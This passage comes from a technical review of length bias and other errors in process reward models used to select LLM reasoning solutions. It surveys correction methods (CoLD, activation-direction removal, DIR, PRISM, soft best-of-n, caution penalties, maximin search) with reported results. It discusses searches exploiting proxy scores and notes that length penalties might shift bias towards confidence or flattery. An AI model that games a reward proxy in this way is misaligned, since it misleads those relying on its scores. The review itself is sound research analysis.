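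Snell and colleagues read the outputs and found that some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added little information, while others were only one or two steps long. The same kind of search could therefore make solutions too long or too short, and an average length could hide both problems.

Both the repetition and the very short solutions may arise because the classifier's scores were estimates of value. Repeating a correct conclusion leaves the chance of success unchanged, so the repeated step can keep a high score and outrank a step that attempts something new. Very short solutions may benefit because a correct partial solution has a lower value when many steps remain. In the earlier 95% example, its value is only 0.60 with ten steps left, so the search would drop it in favour of a hasty answer that the classifier scored at 0.70. Snell and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

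Lookahead search of up to three steps generally did worst for a given compute budget, even though it should have made the scores more accurate. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to stronger exploitation of the PRM's errors and partly to the extra computation. Looking three steps ahead counted as four times the computation, which left a quarter as many candidates. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

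### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering, so a step-level search has many more chances to go wrong. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that PRM-guided beam search didn't consistently beat methods without a PRM on these long traces. They attribute this to a decline in step quality. As the search went on, the expected quality of a step either rose to a peak and then fell, or fell from the start. Stopping the search near the peak gave better results on several mathematics benchmarks.

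Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did get a gain from search on long traces in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million traces from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and used it to guide the smallest of those models. They tested it on 120 problems from four high-school competitions, with a budget of 256 generations. Majority voting without a classifier reached 39.7%. The table compares weighted voting over independent traces with weighted voting after a search.

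| Classifier | Independent traces | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The value model's 2.5-point gain from search equals three problems out of 120. The two existing PRMs gained almost nothing from the same search. Wang and colleagues think this is because the long traces were too different from the PRMs' training data. Like Zhang and Gao's team, they found little benefit from guiding long traces with PRMs, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

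How often the search selects may also matter. Wang and colleagues scored blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the generator's limit was 16,384 tokens, so a trace had at most four blocks. Splitting the same trace at line breaks could produce hundreds of steps. They tested block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024. Accuracy was highest with 4,096-token blocks and fell with smaller ones. The value model was the same in every test, so the loss came from how the search used it.

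When the search returned the highest-scoring trace instead of taking a weighted vote, it lost its advantage over methods that score only complete traces. At larger budgets, the team divided the computation among several independent searches, so a bad early choice in one didn't affect the others.

Using the value model to select blocks during the search contributed to the gain. When the team selected blocks at random but kept the final weighted vote, accuracy was lower at every budget. The benefit was less consistent with a larger generator. With the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, search scored 61.0% overall, compared with 59.6% for majority voting, but on AIME 2025 it scored 59.6%, compared with 67.0%. The value model was trained on traces that the smallest model completed, which may have made it less reliable at scoring the larger model's reasoning.

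Search also shortened the traces, from an average of 12,793 tokens to 11,219. Without search, as many as half of the small model's traces reached the token limit, often before giving an answer. The value model's training data labelled unfinished traces as failures, so training encouraged it to give higher scores to traces that were likely to finish in time. This preference helps find correct answers under this token limit, but it could become a length bias under a higher one, because some of the traces it scores low would then reach the right answer.

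## Correcting the classifier

The simplest repair leaves the classifier alone and subtracts a length penalty from its score:

$$r'(x)=r(x)-\alpha\,\ell(x).$$

Here $r(x)$ is the original score for a step $x$, $\ell(x)$ is the step's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no training, but it assumes that every extra token raises the score by the same amount. The penalty creates a bias if the classifier has no length bias, and makes the bias worse if the classifier already penalises length, as the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested do.

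A length penalty alone barely helped in *CoLD*, by Zheng and colleagues. Their PRM, trained on PRM800K, chose among 16 solutions sampled from Llama-3-70B for each MATH-500 problem. The penalty cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 555.7 to 495.1. Accuracy stayed at 44.8% in one of the paper's tables but fell to 43.2% in another. The penalty probably had no effect on MATH-500 accuracy, because both tables give an average of 58.2% over MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, which fits 44.8% but not 43.2%.

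### CoLD's bias estimator

CoLD tries to estimate how much of each score comes from length. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In this graph, a step determines its own length and correctness, and both affect the PRM's score, along with other features such as fluency. CoLD aims to remove the effect of length while keeping the effect of correctness. Ideally, it would subtract the score that a step of the same length would get if its correctness played no part.

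No such step exists, because a text can't lose its content and keep its wording. CoLD approximates it with a bias estimator, a small language model that is given a scrambled version of the step. Language models represent each token by an ID number, and the scrambling shifts each ID at random by up to five. Only about a tenth of the tokens stay the same, so the estimator's input is mostly nonsense of the right length. Without the scrambling, CoLD's accuracy on MATH-500 was two points lower, perhaps because the estimator started to use the step's content.

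In the full version, the PRM and the estimator train together. If $r$ is the PRM's score, $b$ is the estimator's output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns $b$ into a number between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_r\rho_r^2-\lambda_b\rho_b^2.$$

The first term, a cross-entropy loss, fits the product $r\,\sigma(b)$ to the correctness labels. Here $\rho_r$ and $\rho_b$ are the correlations of $r$ and $b$ with step length. The second term therefore penalises length dependence in the PRM, and the third rewards it in the estimator. But the second term can remove real information if long steps are wrong more often in the training data.

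When the search runs, the corrected score is

$$r^*=r\,\sigma(b)-c\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell=(r-c)\,\sigma(b)-\alpha\ell,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose $c=1.1$ and a wordier version of a step raises $\sigma(b)$ from 0.5 to 0.8. Ignoring the last term, a step with $r=0.9$ drops from −0.10 to −0.16, while a step with $r=0.2$ drops from −0.45 to −0.72. The correction is therefore much harsher on wordy steps that the PRM already doubts, whereas a plain penalty treats both alike.

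With $c=0.7$, the correction changes sign for good steps. The score of the step with $r=0.9$ would rise from 0.10 to 0.16 if the step became wordier. But 0.7 gave the best accuracy for one of the generators, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, so the method can't work only by subtracting a bonus for length.

The table shows what each part contributed on MATH-500 with Llama's solutions.

| Version | Accuracy | Average length |
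|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 44.8% | 555.7 |
| Penalty only | 44.8% or 43.2% | 495.1 |
| Estimator only | 44.8% | 525.0 |
| Estimator and penalty | 48.0% | 370.4 |
| Joint training and estimator | 48.2% | 494.9 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313.2 |

The full method solved 22 more problems out of 500 than the original PRM. Without the penalty, joint training and the estimator chose solutions of almost the same average length as the penalty alone did, but their accuracy was at least 3.4 percentage points higher. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from choosing better solutions, not shorter ones.

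The gain varied with the generator. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 0.2 points with MetaMath-Mistral-7B and by 5.2 points, from 85.2% to 90.4%, with the much stronger Qwen3-Next-80B. Zheng's team also added the estimator and penalty to existing PRMs without retraining them. This usually helped, but accuracy on MetaMath's solutions fell from 43.2% to 42.0% with EurusPRM.

The penalty has to be weak. The main results use $\alpha=0.0001$, which takes 0.01 off the score of a 100-token step. With $\alpha=0.01$, accuracy on Llama's solutions fell to 42.4%, below that of the original PRM, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it fell to 38.8%. The main results use the value of $\alpha$ that had the best average accuracy on the same test problems, so they may be slightly optimistic.

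### Whether shorter choices prove that the bias is gone

Half of the 16 candidates for each problem were lengthened copies of the other half, so choosing an original over its copy shortens the result without changing the answer. If every copy were twice as long as its original, a neutral classifier picking between them at random would return solutions averaging one and a half times the original length. A classifier with a slight bias against length would always return the originals, which would be a third shorter than that average. The fall in length from 555.7 to 313.2 is therefore compatible with either a neutral score or one that now penalises length.

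Accuracy is better evidence that CoLD improved the PRM, because it can rise only if the search chooses a solution with a different answer. But a PRM can rank solutions better and still have a length bias. A direct test would compare the corrected scores of each solution and its copy. Zheng and colleagues plot the two sets of scores, which look much more alike after the correction, but don't report the average difference within pairs. The final formula also includes an explicit length penalty, so it isn't designed to be neutral between two equally good steps of different lengths.

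A test for overcorrection needs long correct solutions and short wrong ones. Fein and colleagues evaluated a different repair with a GSM8K comparison that meets this condition, in which reward models had to choose between a correct answer and a shorter wrong one.

### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its activations, and a final layer turns these into a score. Fein's team looked for a direction in the activations that represents length. They averaged the activations for wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$. For an answer with activations $h$, they then removed the part that lies along $p$:

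$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the final layer is linear, with weights $w$, the new score is

$$w\cdot h'=w\cdot h-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

The subtracted term works like a length penalty, but the reward model's weights set its size and sign. When $w\cdot p$ is positive, the model favours wordy answers and the correction lowers their scores. When $w\cdot p$ is negative, the model favours short answers and the correction raises the scores of wordy ones.

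The percentages show how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
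| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The four newer models recovered between 2 and 19 points on verbose answers and lost almost none on concise ones. DeBERTa stopped favouring long answers but then scored slightly below chance, because length had been almost its only signal.

In a search over GSM8K solutions, the correction helped only DeBERTa, the one scoring model with a strong length bias among ordinary samples. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 questions that had not been used to find the direction. With DeBERTa, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length within a question from 0.297 to −0.005 and raised best-of-64 accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the other four scoring models, the correlation was already within 0.03 of zero, and their average accuracy stayed at 69.4%. The correction helped more models on AlpacaEval,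 where it used new directions found from general instructions. In comparisons adjusted for length, the corrected models' choices beat the original models' choices 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four of the five models, but only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model.

The team compared this with a method by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of score against length over all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what a search compares, the correlation often changed sign or grew. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model's correlation rose from 0.030 to 0.146 and its best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Zheng's team also tried the method on their PRM, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 44.8% to 39.0% while the chosen solutions became longer. Both failures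 fit the earlier warning that a correction fitted across problems can fail to separate length from difficulty.

Some biases don't lie along a single direction. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement with the user, the reward models generally also became less likely to favour agreement with users who were right. Even for length, removing one direction can leave information in the activations. After the team did this to Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a new linear classifier could still tell wordy answers from concise ones with an AUROC of 0.77, though this doesn't show that the score uses that information.

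### Penalising information about length during training

A correlation can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. If a classifier gives low scores to both very short and very long answers, the correlation may be zero even though length strongly affects the score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called DIR that uses mutual information instead. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent.

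DIR trains a reward model on pairs of answers, with a label for the one that people preferred. For each pair, $b$ records whether the preferred answer is the longer one. A small network $q$ tries to predict $b$ from $H$, the difference between the model's activations for the two answers. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimated information about length is

$$\frac1B\sum_i\log q(b_i\mid H_i)-\frac1{B^2}\sum_i\sum_j\log q(b_j\mid H_i).$$

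The first term measures how well $q$ predicts the real values of $b$. The second measures how well the same predictions fit values taken from the whole batch. Suppose the preferred answer is longer in half the pairs. If $q$ always gives the true value a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 1.10. If it always gives 0.5, the estimate is zero. The reward model's loss adds a multiple of this estimate to the usual loss for predicting preferences. The paper prints the term with a minus sign, which would encourage the model to encode length, but the text makes clear that the aim is the opposite. Training alternates between updating the network to detect length and updating the reward model to make length harder to detect.

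On the RM-Bench benchmark, the correlation between the reward model's score and answer length was slightly lower with DIR (0.468) than with ordinary training (0.533). Good answers may tend to be longer on this benchmark, so it is unclear how much of the remaining correlation is bias.

Li and colleagues then used the reward model to train generators by reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DIR averaged 66.2% accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 61.4% for a plain length penalty. Most of DIR's lead over the baseline came from the trivia collection TriviaQA, where it scored 55.9% and the baseline 32.6%. Over the other eight benchmarks, the lead averaged 0.9 points. On GSM8K, DIR reached 84.8%, the baseline 83.9% and the length penalty 76.0%. These experiments used general preference data and didn't include a search over reasoning traces.

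### Training on matched right and wrong steps

The remaining fixes change what the classifier learns from and target errors in general rather than length bias. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRMs score plausible wrong steps too highly because their training data contain too few wrong steps. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of solutions are correct, but 73.1% of steps are, because failed solutions often begin with correct steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones.

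The paper analyses best-of-n with a classifier that only accepts or rejects solutions, so its errors are either false positives (accepting a wrong solution) or false negatives (rejecting a correct one). As shown earlier, accuracy can't exceed the share of accepted solutions that are correct, however many samples are drawn. False positives lower this limit. If the classifier makes only false negatives, accuracy can still approach 100% with more samples, because the classifier never accepts a wrong solution.

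The paper's theorem covers only classifiers that make one kind of mistake. When a classifier makes both kinds, false negatives also lower the ceiling, because they leave fewer correct solutions among the accepted ones. False positives are still the more serious problem when correct solutions are rare, because there are many more wrong solutions to accept.

The proposed method, PRISM, trains a PRM to rank steps instead of labelling each one separately. Each training example has a correct step and a wrong step that follow the same partial solution, and the loss is

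$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{wrong}}).$$

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the team took later steps from the same solution and used them as wrong choices for an earlier point, which brought the total to roughly 220,000. In the kennel problem, "The dogs need 147 kilograms a week" is true, but as the second line of a solution it skips the working. PRISM would train the PRM to score "The Bulldogs eat 6 kilograms a day" higher at that point.

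This could introduce a length bias of its own. A capable generator may combine several calculations in one step, which can look like skipping ahead, so the PRM might learn to favour solutions with many small steps. Agrawal and colleagues don't test for this. They also discard pairs in which the PRM already scores the wrong step higher, because they consider these too hard to learn from. That removes some of the clearest examples of the over-crediting they want to correct.

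On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. If these step-level rates applied to whole solutions and half of the sampled solutions were correct, the ceiling on best-of-n accuracy would rise from 58% to 65%. It would have risen to 67% if the false-negative rate had stayed at 4.3%.

Raising the score required to accept a step can also reduce false positives. That wouldn't help best-of-n with a continuous score, because best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates. But PRISM had a better trade-off between false positives and false negatives over a range of thresholds, so its ranking also seems to have improved. Accuracy rose by up to 33% with best-of-n and up to 22% with guided beam search, although the MATH-500 tests used only 100 problems.

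A 1.5-billion-parameter generator trained with PRISM's scores as the reward reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original PRM's scores. On two harder benchmarks, Minerva and Olympiad, accuracy was slightly lower with PRISM than with the original PRM.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, control the wrong solutions more tightly. They insert an error at a chosen point in a chain of logical steps that a theorem prover has checked. In an invented example, the rule is that everyone who runs a kennel pays a licence fee. The error could be to apply the rule backwards and infer from Anna's paying the fee that she runs a kennel. For most types of error, the prover confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. It then recalculates the later steps as if the conclusion were true, and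 a language model translates the original and corrupted chains into ordinary prose with the same names and setting.

This design should weaken the length confound, because the correct and corrupted chains apply mostly the same rules and so probably have similar lengths. Length would then do little to help a PRM tell them apart. Chi and Wang don't report the chains' lengths or test the trained PRM for length bias, so this benefit is likely but unconfirmed.

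In best-of-8 on seven logic benchmarks, their PRM raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen-2.5-7B. For Qwen, an existing model adapted to mathematics did almost as well, at 61.0%. The Llama PRM remained weak at mathematics. Its average ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, whereas a PRM trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. The inserted errors also come from a fixed set of templates, which may not cover the mistakes generators make in practice.

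### Whether the bias moves elsewhere

Any correction for length may lead the search to exploit some other flaw instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward bias substitution. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of sound reasoning, twice the length, and a confident tone, and that these three vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 solutions then averages 0.72 standard deviations above the mean for both reasoning and confidence. Removing length from the score raises both to 1.25, because length no longer affects which solution is chosen.

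Whether substitution does harm depends on what remains in the score. In this example, the search chooses better reasoning, so the repair is worthwhile even though the chosen solutions also sound more confident. But if the true objective were reasoning minus twice the confidence, perhaps because confident solutions skip their checks, the same repair would lower it from −0.72 to −1.25.

The paper proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't determine the effect of repairing a classifier. It constructs four generators for which the same repair to the same classifier has different results. With the first, the true reward improves and no other bias grows. With the second, the true reward improves but another bias grows. With the third, the other bias grows and the true reward doesn't improve. With the fourth, the repair removes too much. The classifier's results on the fixed test set are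 identical in all four cases, even if the test set includes the true reward of every answer, because the test doesn't involve the generator.

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs for each penalty. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

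| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, didn't change. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. It is less clear that the change in confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because shorter answers may also leave out useful facts or reasoning, and the experiment had no condition that held confidence fixed. The penalties were also set in advance instead of being matched to a measured bias, and this reward model already penalised wordiness on GSM8K, so the result could partly be due to overcorrection.

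Li and colleagues' results suggest that the loss isn't inevitable. Their plain length penalty raised TriviaQA accuracy from 32.6% to 47.2% with one generator and left it almost unchanged, at about 48%, with another. The reward models, penalties and training methods differ too much to tell why.

A penalty on length might also encourage flattery. Lamparth's team examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and found that replies taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on flattery.

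The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had measured enough to rule out substitution. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve showed it improving in the optimised generator's outputs but did not track a stated set of other biases.

They propose testing the corrected classifier on the outputs that result from using it. The test runs best-of-n or a short period of training with the original classifier and again with the corrected one, then compares the outputs' true reward, length, confidence and flattery. They recommend using at least two unrelated generators because the result can depend on the generator. The test can detect only the biases it measures, and because it compares averages, it could miss a large change in a few outputs.

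Part of this evidence already exists for mathematics. Zheng, Fein and Agrawal's teams all measured the accuracy of solutions that their corrected classifiers selected. Where accuracy rose, the correction helped more than any substituted bias hurt, at least for those generators and sample sizes. None of the teams reported whether the solutions selected in these search experiments became more confident or changed in style, so a new bias could still do harm in a larger search.

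Checking for this in best-of-n takes little work, because the same labelled samples can be reused for every $n$, before and after correcting the classifier. Step-level search needs a new run for each version of the classifier, because changing the scores also changes which solutions the generator writes.

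## Making the search depend less on the score

Even a corrected classifier makes mistakes, so several methods leave the classifier as it is and change how the search uses its scores.

### Softening the choice

Instead of always returning the top solution, soft best-of-n draws one of the $n$ solutions at random, choosing solution $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

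With $\lambda=0$ the scores have no effect, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The method needs no extra generation or scoring, but someone has to choose $\lambda$.

Softening limits the harm that rare, overrated traces can do. In the earlier example of a score with a length bonus, best-of-n was right 80% of the time with eight samples but only 22% with 256, because a large pool nearly always contains an approved very long trace. Such a trace scores one point more than an approved medium-length one. With $\lambda=1$, the search is only 2.7 times as likely to choose the very long trace over any given medium-length one, and approved medium-length traces are 24 times as common. Soft best-of-n is therefore right about 76% of the time even in an enormous pool. With $\lambda=5$, the search is 148 times as likely to choose the very long trace, and accuracy falls to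 29%. No value of $\lambda$ does better than about 76% in such a pool, so in this example best-of-8 is more accurate and needs far fewer samples.

Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which still returns the solution with the highest score but varies how many solutions it samples. It draws a number $k$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$ and samples $k+1$ solutions. The winner's rank $u$ then has the density $(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$. This is very close to the ideal density, proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, which gives the highest average rank for a given KL divergence from the generator. When the two have the same average rank, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007. Sampling from the ideal distribution itself would require a sum over every possible text.

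This near-optimality applies only to the proxy score. The accuracy of best-of-Poisson is an average of the accuracies of best-of-n at the pool sizes it draws, so it can't exceed that of best-of-n with the best fixed $n$. Accuracy also declines if $\mu$ is too large, as the team's experiments show.

HedgeTune is the same team's method for choosing $n$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$. It needs a set of outputs with both a proxy score and a true reward. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, and then looks for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, this means solving

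$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

where $r(u)$ is the average true reward at rank $u$. Suppose traces are correct only if their rank is between 0.5 and 0.9. The accuracy of best-of-n is then $0.9^n-0.5^n$, and the equation gives $n=3.2$. HedgeTune rounds this to three samples, for an accuracy of 60%.

The true rewards are the hardest part to obtain. In the main experiment, a gold reward model supplied them for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. For mathematics, the equivalent would be checked answers to problems like those the search will face. Anyone with such labels can also compute the accuracy at every $n$ directly and pick the best $n$, so for best-of-n HedgeTune mostly saves computation. HedgeTune also relies on accuracy having a single peak, which isn't guaranteed.

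Khalaf's team ran a synthetic test on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the top-scoring 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. From about 50 samples upwards, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. A set of 50 samples includes at least one from the top 5% about 92% of the time, which is why best-of-n does badly there. In a test on general instructions, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ kept the peak reward in cases where best-of-n declined. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best $\lambda$ was zero. Neither test used reasoning problems.

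### Marking down unfamiliar answers

Softening weakens the effect of every high score, including the deserved ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues lower only the scores of answers unlike those the generator usually produces, because they expect the reward model to be least reliable on those answers.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's activations at one layer. It learns from answers that the generator writes to GSM8K training problems, and it needs no labels. The network predicts well for answers like those it has seen and badly for others, so its squared error indicates how unusual an answer is. If $T$ is the reward model's activations and $P$ is the prediction, the search picks the answer with the highest

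$$r-\lambda\,\lVert P-T\rVert^2.$$

Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer in the first place.

The table gives the peak accuracy of each method, followed by its accuracy with 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Unfamiliarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
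| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution removes most of the decline on GSM8K. But choosing the most familiar answer, ignoring its reward score, also beats using the reward model alone on all three benchmarks, and on the two harder ones it beats combining familiarity with the reward score. Much of the benefit therefore comes from returning a typical answer.

Typical answers also tend to follow the required format, which may explain part of the gain. In one example, the reward model ranked a detailed wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, even though it didn't follow the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Since the evaluation seems to mark unreadable answers wrong, a simple format filter might achieve some of the same improvement.

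A larger predictor network halved the prediction error but gave slightly lower accuracy than the small ones. Yu's team suggests that it had also become good at predicting the activations for unfamiliar answers, so its errors no longer distinguished them. Predicting the output of a random network, as an older reinforcement learning method does, also worked less well than caution. With 512 samples and the same penalty weight, its accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution.

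The penalty risks rejecting good solutions that are unusual. The predictor is trained on wrong answers as well as right ones, so a common mistake receives little penalty. If 90% of traces make the same mistake and 2% avoid it with a rare method, the penalty favours the mistake. The paper's theorem shows an advantage over best-of-n in a simplified setting that excludes this case. It assumes that the reward model is accurate about every feature that affects true quality and that its errors come only from other features, so unusual features never make an answer better. The risk should be greatest on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. The penalty still helped on MATH-500, but the generator got more than 85% of those problems wrong under every method.

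### Letting solutions vote

Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer. It needs no labels and almost no extra computation, and it keeps one overrated solution from deciding the result. In the first kennel example, best-of-n returned 49, but the vote returned the correct answer, 147.

The vote can return a wrong answer when many traces share an error. Suppose three correct traces for the kennel problem score 0.90, 0.75 and 0.70, while five others treat the kennel as if it held one dog of each breed, answer 56 and score 0.55 each. Best-of-n correctly returns 147, but the vote returns 56 because the scores for 56 sum to 2.75 and those for 147 sum to 2.35.

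In a large pool, an answer's share of the vote is proportional to how often the generator gives it times the average score of the traces that give it. If the right answer appears in 20% of traces and the most common wrong one in 50%, the right answer wins only if its traces score more than 2.5 times as high on average. Drawing more samples makes the same answer win more reliably, even if it is wrong.

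Rare, extreme scores have little effect on these averages, so voting handles the length bonus well. In the earlier example, correct traces have 72% of the total score, so a large vote would almost always be right, even if every wrong trace gave the same answer. This may partly explain why value-guided search on long traces kept its advantage only with a weighted vote.

Shared errors limit voting in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that unweighted majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct levels off near 43% on MATH problems, although coverage reaches 98%. Weighting votes by a good score can raise that limit, but only where correct answers score high enough to outweigh more frequent wrong ones. Letting only the highest-scoring solutions vote, as Cobbe and colleagues did, is a compromise that removes many mediocre wrong traces but gives more influence to overrated ones.

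### Keeping different partial solutions

Most partial solutions don't have an answer yet, so a step-level search can't choose among them by voting on answers. It can still avoid relying on a single judgement by keeping partial solutions that differ from one another.

The maximin search that Joo and Klabjan propose builds this into the choice of survivors. It keeps the set $Q$ of $m$ partial solutions that maximises

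$$\sum_{i\in Q}s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in Q}K_{ij}}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the PRM's score, and $K_{ij}$ measures how similar the PRM's activations are for two partial solutions, from 1 for identical ones to near 0 for very different ones. $B$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the search keeps two of three candidates. Two are near-copies that score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third takes a different approach and scores 0.80. With $B=0.3$, the near-copies have a combined score of 1.78 and a penalty of $0.3\sqrt4=0.60$, leaving 1.18. The better near-copy and the different approach have a combined score of 1.70 and a penalty of $0.3\sqrt2=0.42$, leaving 1.28, so the search keeps that pair. With $B=0.1$, it keeps the two near-copies. If the search keeps only one partial solution each round, the penalty is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect which one it keeps.

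The name comes from the reasoning behind the penalty. Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, and that $B$ limits the size of the errors. The penalty is then the largest total error that a set could have, so the search maximises the worst-case total value. This protects against a PRM that overrates one approach, but protects less against one that overrates length in general, because partial solutions with very different arguments can all be long.

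Ideally, $B$ would come from comparing PRM scores with reference scores. The experiments had no reference scores for steps, so the method sets $B$ for each selection from how much the PRM's scores vary within a partial solution. This needs no labels, but if the PRM gives every step of a wrong solution 0.95, the scores don't vary and the method adds no extra caution. Finding the best set exactly is slow for large pools, so the method uses an approximation that adds 0.27% to the running time with a budget of 16.

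Maximin search had the highest accuracy in 14 of 16 combinations of generator, benchmark and budget (two generators, four benchmarks and two budgets). Four of those 14 were ties, all on AIME problems. On MATH-500 it beat the PRM-guided beam search by an average of 2.8 percentage points and best-of-n by 2.1. On GSM8K it beat each by about one point.

The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 17–35% over the same beam search. Gains on AIME dominate this average. For example, a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 counts as an 88% improvement, although it is a difference of two or three problems out of 30. Averaging the relative gains in the paper's results table gives 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and budget. The text also describes a rise from 6.7% to 13.3% in a setting where the table has 7.8% and 8.9%, so the headline figure may come from a different set of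 runs.

Diversity may account for more of the gain than better use of the PRM does. In the noise test described earlier, maximin search's accuracy fell only from 79% to about 75% at the highest noise level, where the scores are almost useless. The noise also makes the scores vary more within each partial solution, which raises $B$ and shifts the search towards diversity.

### Random selection, rollouts and early stopping

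Yu and colleagues tested two simpler remedies after finding that beam search often discarded every valid partial solution. The first, stochastic selection, randomly chooses which partial solutions to keep, using the same exponential weights as soft best-of-n, where the temperature is $1/\lambda$. The second completes each partial solution once, scores the result with the same value model, and uses that score either alone or averaged with the original.

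They applied each method to selections where the search kept eight of 64 candidates. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often at least one valid candidate survived when the 64 included one. In the last two columns, the models had not trained on any problems of the level tested.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | New level 4 | New level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
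| Random, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Completion, half the weight | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Completion only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

At a temperature of 10, the best candidate is only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as the worst, because the value model's scores lie roughly between 0 and 1. Selection is therefore almost random, yet it kept a valid candidate more often than following the score did.

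A random search would not necessarily solve more problems. The measure requires only one of the eight kept candidates to be valid, which rewards variety. If eight of the 64 candidates are valid, a random choice keeps one on average, while a decent classifier might keep four on most problems and none on a few. The random search would then have fewer good partial solutions to build on, and it would still need the classifier to pick the final answer. Yu's team measured only the selections, not the accuracy of the answers.

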